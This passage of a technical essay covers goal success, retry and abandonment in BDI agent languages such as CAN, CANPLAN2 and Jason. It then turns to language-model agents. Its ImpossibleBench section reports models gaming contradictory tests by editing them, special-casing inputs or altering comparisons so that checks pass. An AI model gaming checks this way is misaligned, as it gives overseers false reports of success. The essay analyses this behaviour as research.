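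The pattern is weaker than CAN's construct in two other ways. It waits for the agent to add one particular belief, whereas *s* can be any formula. The cat's success condition combines two facts, and Hübner and colleagues left such combined goals to future work. The pattern may also respond late. A new belief enters Jason's event queue like any other event, and the interpreter handles one event per cycle, so the robot may take a few more steps of its old plan before `.dropGoal` runs. This cannot happen in CAN, because its check rule has precedence over the plan's next step.

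### Testing throughout or only at the end

All these designs can end a goal in the middle of the agent's work. An agent could instead finish each plan before testing *s* and *f*. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) defines both versions in one framework, where each goal has one list of conditions to test while it has an unfinished plan and another to test while it has none. The usual achieve goal has "drop the goal if *s* or *f* is true" on both lists. The alternative has it only on the second list, so the agent completes every plan it starts, even if it comes to believe partway through that the goal is achieved or impossible.

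Testing only at the end takes little computation, since the agent tests two conditions once per plan. But the longer a plan is, the more steps the agent can waste on a goal that is already achieved or impossible. If a plan never ends, the agent never tests the goal.

An agent that tests the success condition *s* only when its plan ends may also miss an achievement that does not last. Suppose parcel 7 reaches room 214 at ten o'clock, someone takes it away at five past, and the robot's plan ends at ten past. A robot that tests throughout ends the goal with success at ten, while one that tests only at the end finds *s* false and starts again. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues define an achieve goal as a preference for courses of events in which the condition is true at some point, and by that definition the robot that stopped at ten was right. If the staff wanted the parcel to stay in the room, they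 should have given the robot a maintenance goal, because an agent does not test an achieve goal again after ending it.

Delayed information is another problem for an agent that tests only at the end. Suppose the robot delivers the right parcel but the scanner's reading takes a few seconds to reach the belief base. The robot tests *s* as soon as its plan is complete, finds it false and begins a second run, which it has to finish. A robot that tests throughout may also set off again, but it stops at the first test after the reading arrives.

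Testing the success condition throughout a plan can end the plan too soon. If the robot's beliefs also record where a parcel is while the robot is carrying it, `at(parcel7, room214)` becomes true when the robot drives through the door. The check rule then ends the plan before `put_down`, and the goal counts as achieved while the robot is still holding the parcel. The success condition should also have required that the robot no longer be holding the parcel. Testing only at the end would not have revealed this mistake, because the parcel would have been on the floor by then.

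A plan may also contain steps that don't help achieve *s* but are still necessary, such as releasing the lift or closing the mailroom door. An agent that abandons its plan as soon as *s* is true leaves these steps undone. Completing every plan avoids this, but the agent then also carries out steps it no longer needs. Alternatively, the programmer can include the tidying up in *s* or make it a separate goal, so that it no longer depends on the agent finishing the plan.

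The framework also covers agents that treat plan completion as success. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues assume that the agent adds `succeeded(g)` to its beliefs when a plan for goal *g* completes without an error. A perform goal, such as searching an area, is then an achieve goal that the agent tests only at the end, with `succeeded(g)` as its success condition and a failure condition that is never true. An agent that treats every completed plan as a success therefore has a success condition, but the condition tests only whether the plan completed without an error, whatever the goal was.

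Frequent tests take longer when more goals are active and their conditions are more complex. An agent with ten intentions, each with three nested goals, has thirty success conditions to test in each cycle. If these are plain facts, the agent only has to look them up. GOAL allows any formula of propositional logic as a goal and defines achievement by logical consequence, which can take far longer to decide when the formulas are complicated. The Jason pattern avoids repeated testing because the new belief triggers the plan that ends the goal.

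CAN does not test every goal all the time either. It advances one of the agent's programs by one step and then chooses again, so a goal whose condition has come true remains until its own program is chosen. Sardina and Padgham object that a CAN agent may therefore still pursue a goal it has achieved. In their successor language, CANPLAN2, the agent follows a fixed cycle in which it takes one step of one intention, then processes all pending updates from outside, and then ends every active goal whose *s* or *f* is true. They prove that if an agent starts with no active goal whose *s* or *f* is true, it has none at the end of any later cycle. Their rules for ending a goal also need no exceptions, since a goal whose *s* is true becomes an empty program, and one whose *f* is true becomes a test that always fails.

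A test at the end makes more sense when the agent is only working out a plan. De Silva's *BDI Agent Reasoning with Guidance from HTN Recipes* describes a version of CAN with a built-in lookahead planner. The planner treats a declarative goal as its ordinary plans followed by a test of *s*, and does not use the failure condition. It has no outside changes to check for, because no clerk can move a parcel within its calculation, but the clerk can move the parcel again once the robot carries out the plan.

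## Trying again when the goal is still unmet

The robot that took parcel 9 to room 214 had only one plan for its goal, so CAN's interpreter could only run that plan again. An agent with several plans can try again in two ways. It can fall back, which means trying an untried plan after another fails, or it can restart, which means beginning the goal again with all its plans available. Platforms such as JACK could already fall back, but only an agent with a success condition has a reason to restart after a plan completes without failing.

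### Three plans for one parcel

Suppose the robot has three plans for getting parcel 7 to room 214, and that it may use any of them at any time:

- A: take the next parcel from the shelf for room 214 and deliver it.
- B: scan the barcodes on every shelf until one matches parcel 7, and deliver that parcel.
- C: ask a clerk to bring the parcel.

CAN writes a fallback with the operator ▷, where *X* ▷ *Y* means "run *X*, and turn to *Y* only if *X* fails". In slightly simplified notation, Winikoff and colleagues give these rules for a set of plans:

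```
choose      {A, B, C}      →  A ▷ {B, C}     if A's condition holds
fall back   fail ▷ {B, C}  →  {B, C}
discard     true ▷ {B, C}  →  true
run out     {B, C}         →  fail           if no plan in the set has a condition that holds
```

The interpreter takes A out of the set when it chooses it. If A then fails, perhaps because the shelf is empty, only B and C remain and the robot tries one of them. But if A completes and delivers parcel 9, the discard rule throws B and C away. The remaining program is now `true`, *s* and *f* are both false, and the restart rule brings back the original set:

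```
A fails               {A, B, C} → A ▷ {B, C} → fail ▷ {B, C} → {B, C}
A completes, s false  {A, B, C} → A ▷ {B, C} → true ▷ {B, C} → true → {A, B, C}
```

After the second sequence, the program is the same as it was at the start, so the interpreter may choose A again. The rules do not determine which usable plan it picks. An interpreter that always takes the first usable plan will choose A every time, as long as there are parcels on the shelf. One that picks at random from the three would choose A five times in a row only about 0.4 per cent of the time. If A fails and B then completes with the wrong parcel, the restart brings back both A and B, so an interpreter with a fixed order may alternate between them without ever reaching C.

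So the robot handles a plan that fails better than one that finishes without achieving the goal. The discard rule was designed for ordinary events, where a plan succeeds if it completes. The goal construct wraps around these older rules, which still treat completion as success, and only the outer rules check *s*.

A programmer can correct this by ending each plan with a test of *s*. If A delivers the wrong parcel, the test fails, the interpreter treats A as failed, and the robot falls back to B or C. Such a test is a poor substitute for a goal condition but is useful alongside one. The robot now tries every plan once before it restarts. If all three fail, the set is empty, the remaining program becomes `fail`, and the restart rule restores A, B and C.

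### When a subgoal gets stuck

The same restart rule can trap an agent in one part of a larger plan. Sardina and Padgham give the example of an agent whose goal is to quench its thirst and whose subgoal is to buy a can of soda. The shop has sold out of soda but has bottles of water. A CAN agent may wait indefinitely for the shop to restock, while an AgentSpeak agent may drop the whole goal because its current plan cannot continue.

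When the agent cannot use any of its plans for buying soda, the set of plans becomes `fail`, and the restart rule immediately turns `fail` back into the full set. The agent therefore keeps waiting, and the failure never reaches the larger plan, which could have fallen back to water. The programmer can prevent this with a suitable failure condition, such as "the shop has no soda", but has to foresee the problem.

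Sardina and Padgham call this overcommitment. To avoid it, CANPLAN2 changes both ways of trying again. In the simplified rules below, a program is stuck if it cannot take another step, so a finished program also counts as stuck. Inside a goal, *P*₁ is what remains of the current attempt and *P*₂ is the saved set of plans.

```
fall back   P₁ ▷ P₂              →  the next step of P₂    if P₁ is unfinished and stuck,

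and P₂ can take a step
restart     Goal(s, P₁ ▷ P₂, f)  →  Goal(s, P₂ ▷ P₂, f)    if P₁ is stuck, P₁ ≠ P₂,

and s and f are false
```

Under the new fallback rule, an agent abandons a stuck plan only if it has another that it can act on at once. Otherwise it waits, since the obstacle may be temporary and dropping the plan would gain nothing. The new restart rule also requires that *P*₁ and *P*₂ differ. When the soda plan gets stuck, the agent restores the full set of plans for buying soda. None of them is usable, so this set is stuck too, but *P*₁ and *P*₂ are now the same, so the restart rule no longer applies. The soda goal is therefore stuck, and the fallback rule lets the agent switch to water in the larger plan.

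If the shop has no water either, the agent keeps its goal and waits. An intention with no declarative goal ends when it gets stuck like this, but one with a declarative goal ends only for a better reason. Sardina and Padgham also prove that an agent considers alternatives for a larger goal only when none of that goal's subgoals has a usable alternative. The agent therefore preserves as much of its earlier work as possible.

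CANPLAN2 does not solve the problem of the three parcel plans. When A completes with the wrong parcel, the language still discards B and C. The finished program counts as stuck and differs from the saved set, so the restart rule restores A, B and C. Sardina and Padgham acknowledge this weakness. Their rule assumes that when a plan's condition holds, there is good reason to believe the plan will achieve the goal. An agent whose plans are always usable but never work can keep repeating them.

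### Backtracking in AgentSpeak

In Jason, the AgentSpeak interpreter, the programmer decides whether the agent tries again. *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak*, by Bordini and Hübner, defines what happens when an action fails or no plan applies. The interpreter suspends the intention and posts an event written `-!g`, where `g` is the goal whose plan failed. It then runs the programmer's plan for this event, or discards the whole intention if there is none.

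Hübner and colleagues obtain backtracking by adding one more plan to their pattern for declarative goals:

```
-!at(Item, Room) : true
   <- !at(Item, Room).
```

After any failure, including a failed test at the end of a delivery plan, the robot adopts the same goal again. But the pattern keeps no list of the plans it has tried, so Jason may select plan A again. Hübner and colleagues warn that the agent can loop unless the programmer writes each plan's condition so that the plan applies only when it has a chance of succeeding.

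Their exclusive version adds such a list. Each plan starts by storing a belief that the robot has tried it, and its condition requires that this belief be absent:

```
+!at(Item, Room) : not tried(planA, Item, Room) & at(Item, Place)
   <- +tried(planA, Item, Room); (steps of plan A); ?at(Item, Room).
```

With this version, the robot tries A, B and C at most once each. The published pattern does not include the test in the last line, so the programmer must add it. Without the test, if A ran but did not achieve the goal, the plan would still complete and the goal would end as a success.

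The list can also rule out plans that might now work. If B failed only because the scanner's battery was flat, the robot will not try B again even after someone charges the battery. In the published pattern, only achieving the goal clears the list, so if the robot gives up today and a clerk makes the same request tomorrow, the list still excludes the plans the robot tried today.

### Planning when the library runs out

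An agent that has *s* can also pass it to a planner and get a plan that nobody wrote in advance, as PLANEX did when it called STRIPS. Winikoff and colleagues suggested, as future work, using *s* and *f* to derive new plans when the given ones fail. A procedural goal such as `job17` doesn't describe a state for a planner to search for.

CANPLAN2 describes actions the way STRIPS does, which is part of what such a search needs. But its planner only looks ahead through the recipes in the plan library, so it cannot find a solution that uses none of them.

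If an agent's beliefs are wrong, it has to correct them before replanning can help. Suppose the robot still believes that the next parcel on the shelf is parcel 7. Its planner may well return plan A again, because A is the shortest way to reach *s* given that belief.

### What a second attempt can cost

Restarting an agent resets its program but does not undo the effects of the earlier run. After the robot's first run, parcel 9 is in the wrong room, the shelf has one fewer parcel and the battery has less charge. A few more runs of A would move other people's parcels to room 214 as well.

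Bordini and Hübner contrast this with backtracking in logic programming, where a program can abandon one line of reasoning and take up another without having changed anything outside itself. An agent may have to reverse the effects of its first attempt, and they describe the plans for `-!g` as the place to do so. For the parcel robot, a programmer could write:

```
-!at(Item, Room) : misdelivered(Other)
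   <- !return(Other); !at(Item, Room).
```

The robot now takes parcel 9 back before it tries again. If an action in such a clean-up plan fails, Jason drops the whole intention.

An agent needs to avoid repeating effects that are hard to reverse. Suppose a shop's agent has the goal that a customer receives a £40 refund. It sends the refund request, but the connection breaks before a reply arrives. The step appears to the agent to have failed, but the payment service may already have paid. If the agent restarts or tries another payment method, the customer may receive £80. An agent that orders supplies can buy them twice in the same way.

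The remedy is to check the current state before acting again. The agent looks up the customer's payments, adds the result to its beliefs and then tests *s*. The look-up has to come first because the belief base still lists the refund as unpaid, so testing *s* against it would make the agent pay again. Jason's pattern for declarative goals also tests the goal before acting, but only against the belief base.

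Even when the agent looks up the refund, it can wrongly conclude that *s* is false. If the payment service takes an hour to list a refund, an agent that checks sooner will find no payment and pay again. The agent could wait, or treat a pending refund as a reason not to send another. Developers can also give each refund a unique number and have the payment service ignore a second request with the same number, which prevents a double payment even when the agent is mistaken.

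Testing *s* after the second payment is too late to prevent the mistake and may not reveal it. If *s* is "The customer has received a refund", the test still passes after two payments. If *s* requires a total of exactly £40, the test fails after the second payment, but restarting in response would run the refund plan a third time.

Steps that are safe to repeat still take time and resources. An agent can save some of both by checking the current state and skipping any work already done, as PLANEX did. But if the obstacle is still there, neither checking the state nor choosing a better plan will end the attempts, so the agent needs a retry limit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) holds that retry limits remain necessary even when every attempt receives new information.

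### Falling back with a language model

A language-model agent usually has to notice that one approach has failed and think of another, because it has no predefined set of alternative plans. *Hell or High Water* (2025) tests this by making functions unavailable while an agent is using them. The agent can search more than four thousand functions, and it sees their outputs and error messages. Models at the time could often identify the right function, but they struggled to form and carry out backup plans. They often failed to try another approach even when the number of options was artificially restricted.

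Some agents repeat a call that has just failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports this in agents that run on small language models, even when the feedback is perfect. One possible cause, suggested by earlier work on text generation, is that a model is more likely to produce a sentence the more often it appears in the model's context. A failed call stays in the context next to its error message, so the agent may become more likely to repeat the call even though the context also shows that it failed.

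Attempts that share a context are not independent, which affects how much one can expect from repeating them. If they were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, at least one of *k* attempts would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is 87.5 per cent for three attempts with *p* = 0.5. *Feedback That Backfires* cites a model of restarts fitted to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, in which assuming independence overestimates success within three attempts by 17.4 percentage points.

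### Who decides that the goal is unmet

A restart also requires evidence that the first attempt did not achieve the goal. This can come from outside the model, such as from a test or a person, or from the model's own evaluation of its work. Reflexion, a well-known method from 2023, allowed both. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three components in Reflexion. One attempts the task, another evaluates the attempt using tests, a metric or a language model, and the third writes a lesson for the next attempt.

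An agent that relies on its own judgment to decide whether to retry may never do so. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) applied a version of Reflexion to mathematics questions, with a retry only when the model judged its own answer wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B judged its answers correct on every question in two sets, so it never retried. The slightly larger Qwen2.5-3B, running the same code, retried on about a quarter of the questions in the easier set and most of those in the harder one. These were small models answering questions without tools, and larger agents may judge their answers more accurately. But the experiment shows that a loop can include a success check that every completed attempt passes, whether or not it succeeded.

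*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* requires an outside signal to come from a tool or observation available to the agent in actual use. A critique from another call to a language model does not qualify merely because the call was separate. A hidden benchmark test does not qualify either if the working agent sees only the public tests. The same work summarises a 2023 study in which models that corrected their own reasoning often failed to improve and sometimes did worse, while reliable outside feedback helped.

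Recent experiments with outside signals mostly vary what the agent learns about its failure, rather than who decides that it failed. For example, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses one retry message that reports only that the attempt failed and another that adds feedback from a simulated user.

*DecompGym* (2026) measures how much it helps to give a retry the reasons for the earlier failure. Language models design algorithms that break a problem into smaller ones, and a judge audits the method. The first attempt failed in 119 of 972 pairings of a model with a problem. One retry using the judge's reasons solved 94 of the 119, while one fresh attempt from the original task solved 67. The difference was largest after the judge had rejected the method. The next attempt then passed the audit in 42 of 44 cases if it used the reasons, and in 40 of 101 if it did not. The gap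 nearly closed with up to ten attempts, which solved 970 of the 972 pairings with the reasons and 963 without them. So the reasons mainly reduced the number of attempts needed, which matters more when an attempt is expensive or cannot safely be repeated.

Written lessons do not always help. *VRL-Bench* (2026) gave agents up to six trials at tasks such as shopping on a website, and compared three ways of carrying lessons forward with retrying without memory. None of the three was better than retrying without memory in every setting. On the shopping tasks, Reflexion raised success within six trials from 39 to 55 per cent with GPT-5.4 nano, but lowered it from 50 to 46 per cent with GLM-4.7-FlashX. A lesson is the model's own explanation of why it failed, and may be wrong.

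An outside signal is also of little use if the run ends before the agent acts on it. In *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), agents could submit an answer up to three times and received feedback from an evaluator between submissions. When Prime Agent used DeepSeek V4 Flash, 28.92 per cent of its runs ended without a pass before the third submission, while only 9.64 per cent failed all three times. With GLM-5.3, the figures were 24.62 and 9.13 per cent. CAN's restart rule would have continued the runs that ended early, because the interpreter, not the model, applies it.

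Much of the apparent benefit of learning from failure may come simply from having another attempt. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) studies language models that write programs for robots. Of 252 initial failures, a method with feedback from prepared templates recovered 85.3 per cent within five retries, while generating new programs without that feedback recovered 68.3 per cent. The paper therefore recommends comparing feedback after a failure with fixed guidance that the model could have had from the start.

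Every retry in that experiment starts from the original scene, so the robot never deals with the effects of its last attempt. The recovery rates therefore do not apply directly to a robot that has already moved the wrong parcel. They apply even less to an agent that may have sent a refund, because the agent needs to check for that payment before trying again, and a reset would remove it.

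## Giving up a goal that cannot be achieved

Suppose someone throws parcel 7 into the building's incinerator. The robot's success condition, `at(parcel7, room214)`, can never become true, but its failure condition, `sealed(room214)`, stays false because nobody has sealed the room. Under CAN's rules, the robot keeps restarting its delivery plans forever. Winikoff and colleagues wanted to stop agents from dropping goals without a good reason, but the robot can give up only for the reasons its programmer wrote into *f*, which don't include the parcel's destruction.

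In the logical theories behind these languages, giving up a goal depends more on the agent's own beliefs. An agent may give up a goal when it believes the goal cannot be achieved, though the theories differ on what it has to believe.

### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, describe an agent's commitment to a goal by the conditions under which it can drop the goal. They call a goal with such conditions a persistent goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate the definition with the operator CHOOSE in place of the original GOAL. In slightly simplified notation, agent *x* has the persistent goal *p* when all of this is true:

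```
CHOOSE(x, LATER p)                          x chooses that p will be true later
BEL(x, not p)                               x believes that p is false now
BEFORE( BEL(x, p) or BEL(x, ALWAYS not p),  x will believe that p is true, or that it
        not CHOOSE(x, LATER p) )            never will be, before it stops choosing p
```

The definition does not mention plans, so neither a failed plan nor a completed one is a reason to drop the goal. The robot has to keep its goal until it believes that parcel 7 is in room 214 or that the parcel will never be there.

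The last condition sets only how long the agent must keep its goal. A separate assumption, called realism, determines when the agent must give it up. An agent can choose only futures it considers possible, and once the robot believes the parcel has burned, it considers no future possible in which the parcel is in room 214.

Bratman also allowed an agent to give up an intention when it has abandoned another intention that the first was meant to serve. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) illustrates this with a student who comes back to the dormitory at night without a key and plans to climb over the wall. Another student then arrives and opens the door. The first student has not climbed the wall and still could, but no longer has a reason to.

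Cohen and Levesque's full definition covers such cases by adding a condition that, when true, also allows the agent to drop the goal. For the parcel robot, the condition could be that the staff in room 214 have cancelled their request. The theory does not specify what the condition may be, and Meyer and colleagues remark that this makes it difficult to say anything beyond specific cases. If the condition were always true, the agent could drop its goal at any time, and the goal would hardly be persistent.

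### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, describe time as a tree whose branches are the courses of events still open. A statement is inevitable if it is true on every branch from the present and optional if it is true on at least one. With ◇*p* for "*p* is true at some point", their three commitment strategies are rules for how long an agent that intends *p* must go on intending it:

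| Strategy | The agent keeps its intention until |
|---|---|
| Blind | it believes *p* |
| Single-minded | it believes *p*, or no longer believes that ◇*p* is optional |
| Open-minded | it believes *p*, or no longer has optional ◇*p* as a goal |

Suppose a robot is assigned to deliver a parcel, but the parcel has been burned in an incinerator. A blindly committed robot keeps trying to deliver it. A single-minded robot may stop once it learns that the parcel was burned. An open-minded robot may also stop when the parcel is intact, if the delivery is no longer one of its goals.

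By these definitions, dropping impossible goals is single-minded commitment. But Winikoff and colleagues call it "open minded" when they explain CAN's default, in which *f* is a condition that makes the goal impossible, and they cite a paper that Rao and Georgeff published a year later. The label has some basis even in the 1991 theory, because one of its axioms says that an agent can have optional ◇*p* as a goal only if it believes that ◇*p* is optional. An agent that stops believing this must therefore drop the goal, so an open-minded agent may give up whenever a single-minded one may. It may also give up in other cases, which CAN's default does not include. A programmer can add such a case by setting *f* to a condition like "nobody wants the parcel any more".

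Under the same axiom, a blindly committed robot cannot accept that the parcel has burned. An agent's intentions must be compatible with its goals, and its goals with its beliefs, so as long as the robot intends to deliver the parcel, it must believe that the delivery is still possible. Programs do not have this restriction. For example, an agent written in GOAL, which also uses blind commitment by default, can store the fact that a book is out of print and keep looking for it.

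The results of single-minded commitment also depend on whether *p* describes an action or a state, since the strategy applies to both means and ends. When someone moves the chair, the hungry cat may give up if it intends the second jump, but not if it intends to reach food. Rao and Georgeff are particularly interested in an agent that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. It can change what it is trying to achieve, but it doesn't reconsider a means after committing to it.

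CANPLAN2's strategy, which its designers call flexible, has almost the opposite priorities. The thirsty agent keeps its main goal much as a single-minded agent would, but it may switch from soda to water even if it has not bought soda and does not believe that soda is unobtainable. None of Bratman's grounds covers this switch, and an agent that was single-minded about every subgoal would have to wait for the soda.

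### Theories in which every pursuit ends

Rao and Georgeff adopt an axiom that an agent will inevitably give up each of its intentions at some time. Cohen and Levesque make a similar assumption.

Combined with blind commitment, the axiom implies that an agent will eventually believe it has succeeded, because it must stop at some time and may stop only when it believes this. If its beliefs are always true, it will actually succeed. An agent with an impossible goal, such as the robot trying to recover the burned parcel 7, therefore cannot satisfy all these assumptions.

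Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that their theorems are less useful than one would like, because the proof works whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. Munindar Singh made the same complaint about Cohen and Levesque's theory, in which an agent may adopt a persistent goal for something improbable. If the agent never comes to believe the goal is impossible, and is never wrong about whether it has achieved the goal, the theory implies that the improbable thing will happen even if the agent does nothing.

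Creel and colleagues fix this by requiring the agent not to put off acting for ever. Unless it first comes to believe that its goal is impossible, it must eventually believe that it is about to do something that will achieve the goal. This connects success to action, but the requirement describes an ideal agent, and a programmer cannot make the robot meet it just by stating it. The robot also needs a way to find out that its goal is impossible, or another rule for stopping.

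### How an agent could know

A program can stop pursuing a goal on several kinds of evidence, and they do not justify the same conclusion.

| Reason for stopping | What it shows | What the agent can report |
|---|---|---|
| Proof from a model | No sequence of the actions in the model leads to *s* | The goal is impossible if the model is right |
| The programmer's *f* | A situation has arisen in which the programmer wanted the agent to stop | The particular reason, such as a sealed room |
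| No usable plans | The plan library has nothing for the present situation | The agent has no way to proceed at the moment |
| No budget left | Another attempt would exceed the limit | The goal is unachieved and may still be possible |

A planner can prove that a goal is impossible by examining every state its actions can reach. If the building has ten places and one parcel, and the robot can carry one parcel at a time, the robot and the parcel can be arranged in only 110 ways. With eight parcels there are 1.8 billion arrangements, so the search may run out of time, and an unfinished search does not prove the goal impossible. Even a complete search covers only the actions and facts in the model. If the model omits the clerk, who can carry parcels upstairs, the planner may report that a delivery is impossible when the clerk could make it.

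A condition the programmer writes for giving up a goal is quick to test and can draw on knowledge the robot does not have, such as the fact that builders who seal a room keep it sealed for a month. But it covers only the cases the programmer foresaw, and it may be true even when the goal can still be achieved.

Running out of plans is weaker evidence that a goal cannot be achieved. *p* can be optional in Rao and Georgeff's sense because of something another agent might do, so an agent may have no usable plan for a goal that it rightly believes to be possible. Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamics of Declarative Goals in Agent Programming*, mention the lack of a feasible plan as one reason a goal might disappear, but also point out that an agent whose plan has failed can keep the goal and wait for circumstances to improve.

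How much a series of failed attempts reveals depends on how often an attempt would succeed if the goal were possible. Let *q* be the probability at the outset that the goal is possible, and *p* the chance that a single attempt succeeds if it is. If the attempts are independent, the probability that the goal is possible after *k* failures is

*q*(1 − *p*)^*k* / (*q*(1 − *p*)^*k* + 1 − *q*).

With *q* = 0.9, five failures reduce this probability from 90 to 22 per cent if *p* = 0.5, but only to 84 per cent if *p* = 0.1. Five failures at a hard task are therefore weak evidence that it is impossible, and weaker still if the agent made the same mistake each time. The agent may still be right to stop, because a budget limits what the goal is worth to the people who set it. Stopping for this reason is open-minded commitment in one theory and an instance of Cohen and Levesque's extra condition in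 the other.

### Hard cases

The hungry cat's failure condition in the CAN paper is `nofood`, defined as ¬∃X foodat(X), meaning that there is no food anywhere. Suppose the cat's owner fills its bowl at six every evening, and at four o'clock there is no food. `nofood` describes only the present, so it is true at four and CAN ends the goal with failure. Neither theory would let the cat drop the goal, because the cat expects to reach food at six, and a goal is impossible only if it cannot be achieved now or at any later time.

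`nofood` also causes a problem before the cat has looked for food. The cat may start without knowing where any food is, since the plans for its goal include plans for locating it. If the interpreter treats every fact missing from the belief base as false, as many agent languages do, `nofood` is true at the start and the goal fails before the cat can look. If the interpreter instead requires proof that there is no food, `nofood` never becomes true, because a belief base that only states where food is cannot prove that there is none. The programmer could avoid both problems by having the cat record which places it has searched and making *f* true only when it has searched them all.

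An agent may also wrongly believe that its goal is impossible. Suppose a clerk misreads a label and reports that parcel 7 has burned, when parcel 1 burned instead. If *f* includes the destruction of the parcel, the robot drops the goal and deletes its record of it. When the clerk corrects the report an hour later, the robot updates its beliefs but no longer has a goal to resume.

Having only true beliefs would prevent this mistake, but a single-minded agent might still give up. Suppose the robot loses contact with the lift and no longer knows whether it can reach room 214. It no longer believes that the delivery is possible, but it does not believe that it is impossible either. Under Rao and Georgeff's rule it may therefore give up, while Cohen and Levesque's robot must continue because it does not believe that the parcel will never arrive. Rao and Georgeff's success theorem for single-minded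 agents holds only if the agent keeps believing that success is possible, which they say an agent in a real environment cannot guarantee. In practice, the robot should try to find out whether the lift works before it drops the goal, especially if losing the delivery would be worse than checking.

A goal can also be achievable only by means that nobody would accept. Meyer and colleagues describe a proposal by Sadek and Bretier that would commit an agent to every means of achieving what it intends. Critics objected that these include illegal and hugely expensive means. During a train strike, someone who intends to spend a weekend in Paris might be committed to stealing a car.

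Single-minded commitment has a milder form of this problem. It does not require the traveller to steal a car, but as long as stealing one would get the traveller to Paris, the trip is still an option and the traveller must keep the intention. An open-minded traveller may decide that the trip is no longer worth it. For a robot, the programmer can put a cost limit in *f* and leave unacceptable actions out of the plan library. If a language-model agent has no such library, its developers have to restrict its actions in some other way.

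An agent can achieve some goals without ever being able to confirm that it has done so. Meyer and colleagues give an example from Herzig and Longin, in which a general wants another general to receive a message but believes that he will never learn whether it arrived. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, he can still have this goal. Herzig and Longin therefore propose that the goal should be to believe that the message has arrived, which cannot be a goal for a general who is sure he will never know. The robot has the same difficulty with a room that has no scanner, where it may deliver the right parcel again and again because nothing adds the delivery to its beliefs.

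### Suspending a goal

In several of these cases, the agent should stop working on the goal but keep a record of it. An agent that drops a goal deletes the record, so it will pursue the goal again only if someone makes a new request. An agent that suspends a goal stops running plans for it but keeps *s* and *f*, along with a condition for resuming. The cat could suspend its goal until six o'clock, and the robot could suspend the delivery until the lift responds. If the robot had suspended the delivery of parcel 7 when it heard about the fire, it could have resumed the delivery after the clerk's correction.

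When the agent resumes the goal, it should treat it as a new one and test *s* and *f* before looking for plans. It should not continue the old plan where it stopped, because even if the lift is working again, the parcel may have moved.

An agent with many goals can also suspend some of them when they conflict. It keeps all its goals in order of priority and, whenever its beliefs change, works out which ones it can pursue together. A goal that conflicts with a more important one becomes inactive, and it may become active again if the more important goal turns out to be impossible.

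Suspension works less well for a subgoal. When a subgoal fails, the agent can try another way to achieve the larger goal. A suspended subgoal neither succeeds nor fails, so the larger plan is held up too, and the thirsty agent would again be stuck waiting for soda. The agent should therefore suspend a subgoal only if it has no other usable plan for the larger goal, or if waiting would use fewer resources than switching.

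A suspended goal can also stay suspended forever. This wastes less effort than endless retrying, but the person who asked for parcel 7 still gets neither the parcel nor an answer. An expiry date prevents the goal from staying suspended indefinitely, and if the agent tells the person when it suspends the goal, they can make other arrangements.

### Language-model agents and impossible tasks

A language-model agent has no failure condition unless its developers supply one. It can say in its last reply that the task is impossible, but the basic loop ends the same way as when the agent claims success. The model largely determines whether the agent recognises an impossible task and says so.

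In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini tested this with programming tasks from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench. They made the tests that check the agent's code contradict the task's written description. In one version, they changed an expected result, for instance by one. In the other, they added a test that contradicts an existing one by requiring a different result for the same input. An agent that follows the description cannot pass, so any agent that passes has departed from it.

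OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks whose expected result had been altered. Some of the models tested edited the tests. Others wrote code that treated the tested inputs as special cases, changed how the program compares two values, or tracked earlier calls so that a repeated call could return a different result. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

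In these runs, the tests served as the success condition *s*. The agents made the tests pass, and a harness that stopped at that point would have recorded success. A better retry rule would not have helped, because CAN's restart rule also does nothing once *s* is true.

In the remaining 24 per cent of its runs, GPT-5 may sometimes have stopped and explained the contradiction, and sometimes have tried to get round the tests and failed. Measuring how often agents report impossibility requires reading what they said at the end of each run.

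Zhong and colleagues also gave agents an explicit way to stop and refer the task to a person. This greatly reduced the pass rate of the OpenAI models they tried, but had less effect on Anthropic's Claude. The option works like a failure condition that the model itself judges, and the improvement suggests that some of the cheating happened because agents had no accepted way to end a run without passing. Hiding the tests brought the pass rate close to zero, but it also prevents agents working on ordinary tasks from using the tests to find their mistakes, and it doesn't make them more likely to say that a task is impossible.

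A benchmark made up only of impossible tasks cannot detect whether an agent also gives up on achievable ones, since an agent that gave up on everything would get a perfect score. This error matters because most tasks people set are possible. Suppose 5 per cent of tasks are impossible, and an agent reports impossibility on 90 per cent of those and on 10 per cent of the others. Only about a third of its reports are then correct. A harness that dropped the goal after each report would mostly drop achievable goals, so it would do better to suspend the goal and ask a person.

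## Believing the goal achieved when it is not

CAN's interpreter treats the delivery of parcel 7 as achieved when `at(parcel7, room214)` follows from the belief base, whether or not the parcel is in the room. If that belief is false, the robot deletes its record of the goal and the parcel stays where it is. GOAL, CANPLAN2 and the Jason patterns have the same weakness because they also compare the success condition *s* with the agent's beliefs. A separate success condition can therefore stop an agent from mistaking a completed plan for an achieved goal only if the agent's beliefs come from somewhere other than the plan.

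### Two definitions of success

Winikoff and colleagues define success both by the states of the world that a pursuit produces and by the result of the interpreter's rules, which test *s* against the belief base. They state that the two definitions agree, on the assumption that for every condition *c*

*S* ⊨ *c* if and only if *B* ⊨ *c*,

where *S* is the state of the world and *B* is the belief base. This result shows that the rules implement the definition about the world correctly. It does not show that any robot's beliefs are accurate.

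The "if and only if" combines two assumptions, and an agent can violate one without the other. If *s* can follow from the agent's beliefs while it is false in the world, the agent may stop pursuing a goal it has not achieved. If *s* can be true without following from its beliefs, the agent may keep working on a goal it has already achieved, like the robot that delivers to a room with no scanner.

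Overlooking success is easier to correct than wrongly believing *s*, because the agent continues to test *s* and a later observation can still end the goal. An agent that wrongly believes *s* has already ended the goal and will not test *s* again.

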